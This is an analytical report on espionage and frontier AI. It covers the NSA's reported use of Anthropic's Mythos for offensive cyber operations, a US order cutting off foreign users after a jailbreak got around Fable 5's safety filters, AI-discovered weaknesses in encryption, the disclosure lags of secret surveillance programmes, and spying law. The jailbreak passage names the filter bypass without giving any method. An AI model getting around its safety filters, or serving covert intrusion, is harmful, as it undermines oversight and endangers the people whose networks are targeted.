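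The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, another American developer. After public criticism, OpenAI added safeguards to its contract, and the Pentagon accepted them. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* takes this as a sign that the dispute with Anthropic was partly political. OpenAI's terms may also have been easier for the Pentagon to accept, since Axios had found that the deal did not explicitly forbid using purchased records.

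None of these limits protected foreigners. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, points out that even Anthropic objected only to domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could have accepted both of Anthropic's conditions and still used Claude to sort through foreigners' messages, including those the NSA collects under Section 702. Irion also doubts that contracts can restrain an army, and thinks only limits built into the model would be reliable.

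Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the label in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, giving weight to the government's interest in choosing its suppliers during a war. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

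The armed forces apparently used Claude in the war with Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* mentions a March report that the Pentagon had used the model before and during the fighting. According to anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine, this continued after Hegseth announced the ban. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has publicly acknowledged only the least controversial uses, which were condensing large amounts of information into reports for analysts and helping to plan logistics.

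### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos Preview, and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

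The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (19 April 2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The NSA's British counterparts said they also had access to the model, through their government's AI Security Institute.

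In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use the model and adapting it for particular tasks. One source expected it to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran. The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the Pentagon's ban exempted the NSA's use of the model.

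The evidence that the NSA had Mythos is strong. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources, and a senator later discussed it in public. The evidence that the NSA used Mythos offensively is weaker, because the many articles about it all repeat the *Financial Times*, which cited unnamed sources. The claim is still plausible, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job and Mythos is unusually good at finding ways into them.

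Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* notes that Anthropic had restricted Mythos so that selected institutions could build defences. The same restriction gave the NSA an advantage over everyone who had to defend a network without the model. A person close to Anthropic defended the arrangement to the *Financial Times*, arguing that adversaries were probably building similar tools. That may be true of China, but most of the other countries the NSA spies on could not build such a model.

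Mythos also raises the old problem of which flaws to report. If the NSA does not report a zero-day it found with the model, Glasswing members who search the same software may find it too and get it fixed, so the NSA's finds could lose their value faster than EternalBlue did. By early June the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The NSA has not published its own count.

### Which American agencies got access first

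On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, did not have Mythos, though the NSA was using it and a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was still negotiating access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. By then CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were more limited than he would like. This lack of staff and resources may explain the delay better than any decision to put attack before defence.

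In April the White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials had security concerns, but they also feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power and that new users would limit the government's own access. If the report is right, the government left some companies with weaker defences partly to protect its own use of the model. But by early June, after weeks of work with the government and industry, Anthropic had widened the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries.

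CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, according to people familiar with the matter (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). It had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) cited three sources, one of them in the White House, who said officials had discussed making CISA the centre for scanning all federal agencies' networks. An unnamed insider told CPO Magazine that a CISA team was already checking government software with Mythos and had found a "large number" of flaws. The civilian defenders thus started about two months after the NSA, and each week of delay mattered to anyone with unrepaired software.

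### The June order against foreign users

On 9 June Anthropic released two more models, Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to the public. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that detected dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker system.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order applied worldwide and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check the nationality of millions of users, so it shut down both models for everyone. According to TechSpot, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

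The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had reported the jailbreak to the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the method was narrow and that models without such controls, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had similar weaknesses. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read the research and agreed. The government did not publish its technical reasoning. Fried thinks the broader motive was to keep the best American models from China, as the United States already does with advanced chips. The jailbreak alone does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used it too.

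Another explanation, which spread quickly, came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. He said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, an American official then told the defence editor of *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been testing the security of internal networks. Neither version shows that Mythos attacked anything without permission, and the public still does not know how well it did in the test.

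The order also disrupted the NSA. Two unnamed people told Defense One that some of the agency's analysts had lost access to Mythos 5, though the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. The official who corrected Warner said the NSA's testing teams had also lost access, because their permission came through Project Glasswing. The government had apparently not planned for the order's effect on its own agencies.

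The order treated allies no better than rivals. By Fried's and TechSpot's accounts, it made no exception for the British, Canadians, Australians or New Zealanders, whom the NSA had left off its 2010 list of foreign powers. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which British agencies had been using. A French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning a foreign government's power to turn off technology that Europe depends on. The council had no influence over the decision and could only urge Europe to become less dependent.

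The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, after Anthropic reportedly agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the US government its future models before their public release. A few days after the shutdown, the administration had also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with approved partners.

Later in June the Five Eyes warned that frontier AI could sharply change the threat from hackers within months, and said that attackers and defenders would both work faster. The advice was useful to countries outside the alliance, but most of them had no access to the strongest models, and one of the five was reportedly preparing to use such a model for attack.

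### The NSA's wish for "all" models

On 2 June, before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. Fried says it requires companies to give the government access before release. Most other accounts describe it as voluntary, including Tom's Hardware, which says that under the order the government asks companies to hand over their most advanced models 30 days before anyone else gets them. The voluntary reading is better supported, but companies had a strong reason to comply after seeing a competitor lose its market in 90 minutes.

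The NSA took a leading part in this testing. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies taking part.

Governments have a good reason to test a model before criminals can use it, but an agency that tests how well a model breaks into computers also learns how to use it for that purpose. For up to 30 days, hardly anyone outside the company and the government would have the same model, and foreign governments would not know what it could do. The advantage from each model may be short, since Semafor puts the best openly available models less than a year behind the leaders, but the NSA would keep getting newer models.

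### AI discoveries that weaken encryption

On 2 December the NSA publicly told the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. It said frontier AI companies had made discoveries that affected the security of the encryption now in use, and had privately given the government the details. Such discoveries could help a spy agency more than any single software flaw.

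Most online encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve some of them, so engineers have been switching to post-quantum methods that rely on different problems. The NSA advised switching sooner, and told operators to isolate and monitor systems that they could not upgrade at once. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new equipment for national security systems was already required to meet the post-quantum standard from 1 January 2027, and that an earlier executive order had moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030.

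On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office jointly said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both statements can be true because spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until they can read them, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit still endangers secrets that must be kept for years. The NSA accused adversaries of collecting messages for this purpose, and CBS News notes that American intelligence agencies do it too.

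The discovery is still secret. An American official would not tell the *Wall Street Journal* which companies had made it, but said the NSA's warning did not concern the work Anthropic had published two days earlier. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries the newspaper's report, adds that it is unclear how significant the findings were. In Anthropic's work, an unreleased version of Claude found a new approach to the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Cryptographers who examined it said a practical attack was still far away, and one of them, Christopher Peikert, said it did not improve on known attacks against the standards themselves.

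The warning is evidence of restraint. With Dual_EC and EternalBlue, the NSA appears to have kept quiet about weaknesses it could use. This time it told everyone to upgrade, which will eventually protect foreigners' messages as well as American ones. It may have had little choice, because several companies already knew about the weakness and their researchers could have published it. Until the upgrades are finished, the US government knows more about the weakness than nearly all the people whose messages it affects.

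### Who could check any of this

Congress has the strongest powers over the NSA, and its intelligence committees can question the agency in secret. Warner's remark shows that at least one senior member had heard about Mythos. But voters had only his recollection and an unnamed official's correction, with no way to tell which was more accurate. Congress had also passed few laws on how the government may use AI.

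Anthropic's lawsuits were about how the government treated the company, so even a complete victory would not settle whether the NSA may use Mythos against a foreign ministry. The government usually needs no approval from the surveillance court or any other judge to break into a foreigner's computer abroad.

AI companies know more than judges or most legislators about what their models can do, and Anthropic showed that a company can refuse a government. But it refused only two uses, neither of which was spying on foreigners, and it lost Pentagon contracts to competitors as a result. Its engineers inside the NSA may know what the agency does with Mythos, but they were there to help the agency. A company also may not be able to monitor a model on a classified network the way Anthropic monitored the Chinese hackers.

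In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint the person to oversee it. An auditor might catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, but the accord does not cover the government's use of the companies' models.

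Irion thinks foreign governments have been poorly prepared. She wants the EU to demand the same safeguards for its citizens' data that Americans have, and she favours a binding treaty on the use of AI for surveillance. China is the only foreign state that has obtained a regular channel to Washington on the dangers of AI since the summer. After Trump met Xi in September, the American side announced a line for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks. The line could help stop a misunderstanding from growing into a crisis, but Beijing would have to detect an intrusion before it could use the line to complain about espionage.

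## How secret programmes came to light, and how long it took

Governments cannot object to programmes they do not know about, and most learned of the ones that affected them years late. The table gives the disclosure lag for 14 cases, measured to the first public account backed by documents, forensic evidence, official confirmation or several consistent witnesses. The lags are approximate because they are differences between calendar years.

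| Case | Start | Exposure | Lag in years | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | US legislature, after an insider lead and press reports |
| ECHELON | 1966 | 2001 | 35 | Foreign legislature, after journalists |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | Journalists with leaked agency histories |
| UNSCOM eavesdropping | 1996 | 1999 | 3 | Journalists, then partial official confirmation |
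| Merkel's phone | 2002 | 2013 | 11 | Journalists with a leaked record |
| Dual_EC | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | Insider, after researchers' warnings |
| Stuxnet | 2006 | 2010 | 4 | Security companies |
| PRISM | 2007 | 2013 | 6 | Insider |
| Belgacom | 2010 | 2013 | 3 | Victim and insider |
| African Union headquarters | 2012 | 2018 | 6 | Journalists, from the victim's staff |
| NSA searches on Danish cables | 2012 | 2021 | 9 | Journalists, from insiders |
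| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier | 2023 | 4 or more | Security company and foreign governments |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | 2024 | 3 or more | Journalists, then foreign governments |
| NSA's use of Mythos | 2026 | 2026 | Under 1 | Journalists |

Several of the start dates come from evidence that surfaced later. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* found that the NSA's copies of telegrams went back to August 1945. NSA papers that *The Intercept* published in 2015 trace ECHELON to 1966. *Der Spiegel* reported that Merkel's number had been on an NSA target list since 2002, and GCHQ slides suggest that the agency had access to Belgacom from 2010. The dates for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are only the earliest that investigators have found.

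The evidence is weakest for the African Union and Danish cases. The Mythos entry is also uncertain, because Axios did not say when the NSA began using the model, and Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the story. The short lag applies only to the news that the NSA had the model. If the agency has used it in a live operation, that operation is still secret.

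### Interception and intrusion

The programmes took a median of six years to come to light, with a range from under one year to 50. The median does not depend much on the standard of evidence. Campbell wrote about ECHELON in 1988, researchers warned about Dual_EC in 2007, and the *Baltimore Sun* reported on Crypto AG in 1995. If those earlier accounts count as disclosure, the median falls only to five years.

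Interception stayed secret longer than intrusion. The seven interception cases (SHAMROCK, ECHELON, Crypto AG, UNSCOM, Merkel's phone, PRISM and the Danish cables) took a median of 11 years to come to light, compared with four years for the five intrusions (Stuxnet, Belgacom, the African Union, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon). The comparison excludes Dual_EC, which was a weakness in a published standard, and Mythos, which is a tool.

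All seven interception cases came to light through people or papers from inside a government, because tapping a cable or picking up a radio signal leaves nothing on the victim's equipment. An intruder has to run commands on someone else's machine, and the owner may notice. Stuxnet was discovered because infected computers kept restarting. Belgacom found malicious code on its own network, but needed Snowden's documents to learn who had put it there.

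But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because three of the interception programmes began in 1970 or earlier and all the intrusions began in 2006 or later. Among interception programmes that began in 1996 or later, the median time to come to light is seven and a half years. With four cases in one group and five in the other, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Intrusions can also stay hidden for a long time, as Fast16 apparently did for 21 years.

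Exposure often came too late to stop the programme. SHAMROCK had ended before the Senate revealed it. By the time the other operations became public, the CIA had sold Crypto AG's assets, the inspectors had left Iraq, and the African Union had replaced its servers. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. Koza's surveillance of the Security Council, for example, had to stay secret only until the vote.

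### The missing cases

The table can include only exposed programmes. A programme that is still secret has no lag to record, though it may be older than most of those listed. The typical lag for all programmes is therefore probably longer than the table's median of six years, but nobody knows by how much. Adding seven programmes that never come to light would raise the median to 11 years, and adding 14 would raise it to at least 50.

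A second problem is that the table leaves out recent programmes that are still secret. The 11 cases that began in 1996 or later have a median lag of four years, while the three older ones took 30 years or more. This does not show that secrets now come out much faster, because a programme that began in 2016 can appear in a table made in 2026 only if someone exposed it within ten years. One that began in 1996 and stays secret as long as Crypto AG did will come to light in 2046.

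This effect can be large. Suppose governments start the same number of programmes every year, and half come to light after three years and half after 30. Someone looking back in 2026 would see both kinds among programmes from the 1980s, with an average lag of 16.5 years, but only the quick ones among programmes from the 2010s, with an average lag of three years. Exposure would seem to have become more than five times faster, even though the actual lags had stayed the same.

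The choice of older cases adds to the illusion. People still discuss SHAMROCK and Crypto AG partly because they lasted so long. MINARET began in 1969 and came to light only six years later, in 1975.

Exposure may really have become faster, because security companies now examine millions of computers and one employee can copy more files in an afternoon than a clerk could once have photographed in a year. These 14 cases cannot show how much difference these changes have made.

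Some cases can also stay hidden after a programme becomes publicly known. Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, said in early 2026 that "we will never find" some of the sites Volt Typhoon had broken into in the United States and other NATO countries, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Several of the largest American electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but Lee did not expect water utilities ever to be able to. American officials said any victim count they gave was probably too low.

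Lee has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, since Dragos sells the kind of monitoring he thinks these utilities lack. But his explanation is sound, because a small water company without the staff or records to detect a careful intruder will report nothing, and outsiders can't tell it from a company that nobody attacked. Dragos also found that a separate group, which it calls Sylvanite, broke into utilities and then handed its access to Volt Typhoon. A utility that discovered only the first break-in might not realise that Volt Typhoon had gained access too.

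### A model of how secrets leak

Bigger secrets should be harder to keep, because more people can give them away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula so that he could test claims such as a faked moon landing. The model has two steps:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The first line gives φ, the yearly rate of exposure. The second gives L, the chance that the secret has come out after t years.

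Grimes estimated p, the chance per year that any one person involved exposes the secret, from three scandals: PRISM, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each scandal had at least a one-half chance of being exposed by the time it was. He used high figures for the number of people involved so that his estimates of p would be low. For PRISM he counted all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees and a lag of six years, which gives a p of about four in a million. The Tuskegee figure is almost the same, and the FBI figure is about 60 times higher.

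For a programme that 1,000 people know about, the PRISM figure gives a φ of about 0.0041 and a 4 per cent chance of exposure within ten years. The FBI figure gives a φ of about 0.22 and an 89 per cent chance. The model's prediction therefore depends heavily on which case the figure comes from. If only 100 people know, the PRISM figure gives a chance of about 1 per cent over 30 years, which would make it unsurprising that SHAMROCK stayed secret for so long.

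The original paper also contained a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed it out three days after publication. For groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes's formula applied the final year's low rate of exposure to all the earlier years, when more people had been alive to talk. For one group of 5,000, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed.

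Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published that March, fixed this by adding up the risk over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The integral runs from the start of the programme to the present, so L can never fall. The new formula gives the same answer as the old one when the number of people stays the same. Grimes based his main conclusions on groups of constant size, so the new formula does not change them or the example of 1,000 people.

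The correction left the harder problems in place. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes states that the model treats each leak as independent of earlier ones. In practice one leak affects the next, because a prosecution may frighten colleagues into silence and a scandal may encourage them to speak. One person can also expose many programmes at once. PRISM, Dual_EC and GCHQ's part in the Belgacom intrusion all came out in 2013 through Snowden. If he had said nothing, all three might still be secret, so the 14 cases in the table are not independent tests either.

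It is also unclear whom to count. Hagen objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its employees know a particular secret. If only 1,000 people had known about PRISM, the estimate of p would be 30 times higher. Hagen also cites the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who points out that the people who exposed the three scandals Grimes used had not taken part in them. For a modern agency, the number of people who can open the files may matter most, and it can be far larger than the number who work on a programme.

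All three scandals Grimes chose had come to light, so they may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes admits this, but thinks his high figures for the number of people involved more than make up for it. Nobody can check whether they do, because the error from using only exposed scandals depends on programmes that are still secret. Martin Robbins, another commenter, said that three examples, one of them so far from the others, could not give a general value of p. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

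Hagen's most relevant objection for intelligence programmes is that a leak often fails to expose the programme. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Thomas Drake and William Binney of the NSA also spoke out, but few people paid attention. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. The model counts all four men's disclosures as the same kind of event.

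The formula is nearly useless for predicting when a particular programme will come out, but it still helps in comparing programmes. Other things being equal, a secret that a dozen officials share is much safer than one that needs thousands of engineers.

### The part that oversight bodies played

SHAMROCK is the only case in the table that the responsible state's own legislature fully exposed. The House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights began its own investigation in August 1975, prompted by a press report. Despite "intense Executive branch efforts" to curtail or postpone its hearings, it held the first public one on 23 October, six days before the NSA's director testified to the Senate's Church Committee.

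Later overseers often knew about a programme but could not tell the public. The surveillance court had approved the bulk collection of phone records, and the intelligence committees had learned of it in secret briefings. Senator Ron Wyden warned in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the law. Secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant, and the public learned of the collection two years later through Snowden's leaks.

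In August 2020 the board that supervises Denmark's intelligence services publicly criticised FE, the military intelligence service, after one or more insiders had given the board documents. The government suspended the agency's leaders. Journalists, rather than the board, revealed the spying on Denmark's neighbours. In December 2021 an official commission rejected the board's main criticisms.

Journalists also disclosed the NSA's use of Mythos before Congress did. Warner made his remark about the agency's tests on 11 June 2026, more than seven weeks after Axios had reported that it was using the model, though he added information that journalists had not found. According to Cumhuriyet's *İddia*, a Turkish report, an unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could have broken into them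 as quickly.

None of the 14 cases first reached the public through a court or an agency's own inspector general, so foreigners could not have relied on these bodies to reveal the programmes aimed at them. Such bodies may have stopped other programmes without outsiders knowing.

### What happened to the people who disclosed

Drake first told his superiors and congressional staff about what he saw as waste and illegality at the NSA, and turned to a newspaper reporter only when that had failed. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, misusing a government computer. He got a year's probation, but he had lost his career. FBI agents raided Binney's home with guns drawn in 2007, but he was never charged.

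Snowden said that Drake's treatment had persuaded him not to rely on official channels. American prosecutors charged him with espionage in June 2013, and he has lived in Russia since. The charges still stand, although two appeals courts later found the phone records programme unlawful. His critics also have a serious case, because the House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that most of the files he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that many concerned military programmes. Foreigners might still value the files, which described spying on them that American law allowed.

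Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave WikiLeaks the diplomatic cables, received a 35-year sentence and served seven years before Obama shortened it. In Britain, prosecutors charged Katharine Gun over the Koza memo but dropped the case in February 2004, while her lawyers were demanding the government's legal advice on the Iraq war. Danish police arrested Lars Findsen, FE's suspended head, in December 2021 on suspicion of leaking state secrets. He spent more than two months in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2023.

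Rank seems to have helped people avoid punishment in the United States. Obama pardoned Cartwright, the retired general who lied to investigators about the Stuxnet leak, before sentencing. No American official went to prison for running SHAMROCK or the later collection of phone records, so the people who disclosed secrets bore almost all the personal risk.

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He knew nothing about the CIA's ownership of the company. Crypto AG paid a million dollars for his release, then dismissed him and asked him to repay it. His public complaints led some of the first reporters to the story.

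The insiders whose names are public all came from democracies. They faced prison, but they had lawyers, newspapers that would print their documents and, sometimes, courts that took their side. An employee of a Chinese or Russian agency has few of these protections. In 2016 Chinese state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician, to death for selling secrets to a foreign intelligence service. Selling secrets to spies differs from giving them to the public, but his death sentence shows how large the risk could be.

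This is probably why the table contains no Chinese or Russian interception programme. Both countries have large signals intelligence agencies, but almost nobody who works for them can safely talk.

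## Whether tolerance of espionage makes this record a poor guide to an AI club

Governments expect other governments to spy on them, and no general treaty forbids it. A minister who learns that his calls were tapped may be annoyed, but nobody has broken a promise to him. The record of the great powers could therefore be a poor guide to how a frontier AI club, a small group of states that alone held frontier AI systems, would behave. The club's members would presumably have agreed to rules, and a government that spies where others tolerate spying may still keep its word.

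The Cold War partly supports this objection. The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout it, yet neither deliberately tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere after they banned such tests in 1963. If the question is how states behave under agreed rules, many of the best-known cases, such as ECHELON or the theft of American personnel files, are not relevant.

### What the law says about spying

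*Confronting and Adapting* (Deeks 2016) describes two camps of lawyers. The "realpolitik" camp holds that international law does not restrain most spying. Many of its members cite the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court held that states may generally do what no rule prohibits. Others argue that spying is so common that custom has made it lawful. The "formalist" camp replies that a treaty binds every part of a state, including its spies.

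The argument from custom is weak. Navarrete and Buchan (2019) point out in *Out of the Legal Wilderness* that a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it openly and believe they have a right to. Most spying is secret, and governments caught at it tend to deny it, refuse to comment or plead necessity rather than claim a legal right. Navarrete and Buchan argue that lawyers have to judge each operation by its method. Sending agents into another country without its consent breaches its sovereignty, but listening from one's own territory does not. The method matters even in the Merkel case, because *Der Spiegel* reported that the Americans had tapped her phone from their embassy in Berlin, and the Vienna Convention limits what a state may do from its embassies.

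Hacking is harder to classify because the spy never crosses the border. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), says that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method may. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes this rule. Most of the experts thought that copying data from a foreign computer broke no rule, however serious the theft. In 2018 Britain's attorney general denied that there was any specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace.

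The African Union disagrees. Its Peace and Security Council issued a common position in January 2024, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024). According to the passage in Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) notes that this covers spying that does no damage, and that the union was speaking for 55 states. Few of them could spy on Washington or Beijing in return, and the union's own headquarters is among the alleged victims of spying. France, which has capable hackers, also takes a strict view of sovereignty, so the dispute is not simply between strong and weak states. But the objection assumes that everyone accepts spying, and many of the governments spied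 on do not.

Deeks proposes a compromise in which states would read the rules strictly when an operation affects private individuals and more loosely when it affects other governments, because governments can defend themselves and respond. That reasoning is sound for France or Germany, but less so for Guinea, which could do little about the NSA's interest in its vote.

She also gives four reasons why states have resisted limits on spying. Limits are hard to verify, states want to protect an advantage, they regard spying as vital to their security, and they cannot discuss limits without revealing what they can do. The first two reasons also hindered the UN talks. All four would apply to the secret use of frontier AI, so members of a club might agree on rules for training and selling models without restricting their intelligence agencies.

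### Timor-Leste's case against Australia

One small country, Timor-Leste, did take its complaint about spying to court. It had signed a treaty with Australia in 2006 to share the revenue from a large gas field in the sea between them. It later accused Australia of bugging its side during the negotiations and argued that this made the $40 billion treaty invalid, according to HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014). The main witness was a former Australian intelligence officer. SBS's *ICJ orders Australia to stop spying on East Timor* places the bugs in the Timorese parliament, but most other accounts place them in the cabinet's offices.

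Timor-Leste took the claim to arbitration in 2013. On 3 December, before the hearings, Australian security agents raided the Canberra office of Timor-Leste's lawyer, Bernard Collaery, and seized documents and data about the case. Timor-Leste asked the International Court of Justice to intervene. Australia's attorney-general promised in writing to restrict who could see the material, but the judges found that this did not entirely remove the risk. In March 2014 they ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and ensure nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, as the American Society of International Law summarises. They also ordered Australia, by 15 votes to one, not to interfere in Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

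The Law Society Journal's *Timor-Leste v Australia* interprets the court's order as accepting that a state has a right to confidential legal advice, at least when it is trying to settle a dispute. The court never ruled on the bugging, and Australia has not admitted it. The court adjourned the case so that the two governments could negotiate, Australia returned the documents in 2015, and Timor-Leste withdrew the case. In 2018 the two countries signed a new treaty that gave Timor-Leste at least 70 per cent of the field's revenue.

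The allegation is directly relevant to an AI club because it concerns spying on the negotiation of an agreement. A country bargaining with the club for access to frontier AI would have to assume that the members knew the worst terms it would accept. Timor-Leste eventually got a better deal, but it had a witness from inside the Australian intelligence service, and Australia accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States, China and Russia do not accept that jurisdiction in general, so a similar claim against them would probably never reach a judge.

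### Sorting the record by the rules in force

One way to test the objection is to ask what rule, if any, applied to each act. The table groups some of the main cases by the firmest rule that the responsible state seems to have broken. Some placements are debatable, and several depend on attributions that the accused government denies or has never confirmed.

| Rule in force at the time | Cases |
|---|---|
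| No rule clearly forbade it | Interception of satellite signals from home territory; sale of rigged Crypto AG machines; theft of American personnel files |
| A voluntary norm, a political promise or an agreement between agencies | Chinese theft of trade secrets after September 2015; the Kyiv blackout of December 2016; NSA searches that breached its terms with German and Danish intelligence |
| Binding law, at least arguably | Stuxnet; spying on the United Nations; misuse of the weapons inspectorate in Iraq; unlawful domestic collection |

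The cases in which governments broke no rule support the objection. They show that governments use an advantage when they have one, often against friends, but they show little about whether governments keep promises.

The broken promises are more troubling. The Obama–Xi agreement was specific and public, and China had apparently broken it by 2018. The NSA's terms with German and Danish intelligence were agreements between partners, so they resembled a club's internal rules even more closely, yet the German inquiry found a clear violation. Russia had accepted the UN norm on infrastructure a year and a half before the second Ukrainian blackout. However, the norm was voluntary and badly worded, and some lawyers would say binding law already forbade the attack.

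The best test is how states behave when binding law applies, and it applies to sabotage even when the sabotage is secret. Forcese (2016), in *Pragmatism and Principle*, argues that the ban on intervening in other states' affairs applies equally to covert and open operations. The first Tallinn Manual (2013) reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids.

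A 1946 convention makes the UN's premises inviolable and protects its property from interference. The United States, Britain, Russia and China are all parties. In August 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported, citing Snowden's files, that the NSA had got into the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012 and had caught Chinese spies eavesdropping on the organisation the year before. That October a UN spokesman said the American authorities had assured the UN that they were not monitoring its communications and would not do so. Documents leaked in 2023 described private conversations of the secretary-general, António Guterres. The UN protested that such surveillance was inconsistent with the convention. If the documents are accurate, the United States seems to have disregarded both the treaty and its 2013 assurance.

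States have also exploited and spied on international inspectors. The United States used UNSCOM's access to Iraq to collect its own intelligence, although the UN Charter requires members to respect the international character of UN staff. Russia targeted another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of which it is a member. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four GRU officers in The Hague. Their car, parked beside the organisation's headquarters, was full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The organisation's laboratories had just examined the nerve agent used to poison a former Russian spy in Britain. Russia said the men were on a routine visit. Any serious agreement on AI would need inspectors with similar access, and both its members and its targets would have reason to spy on them.

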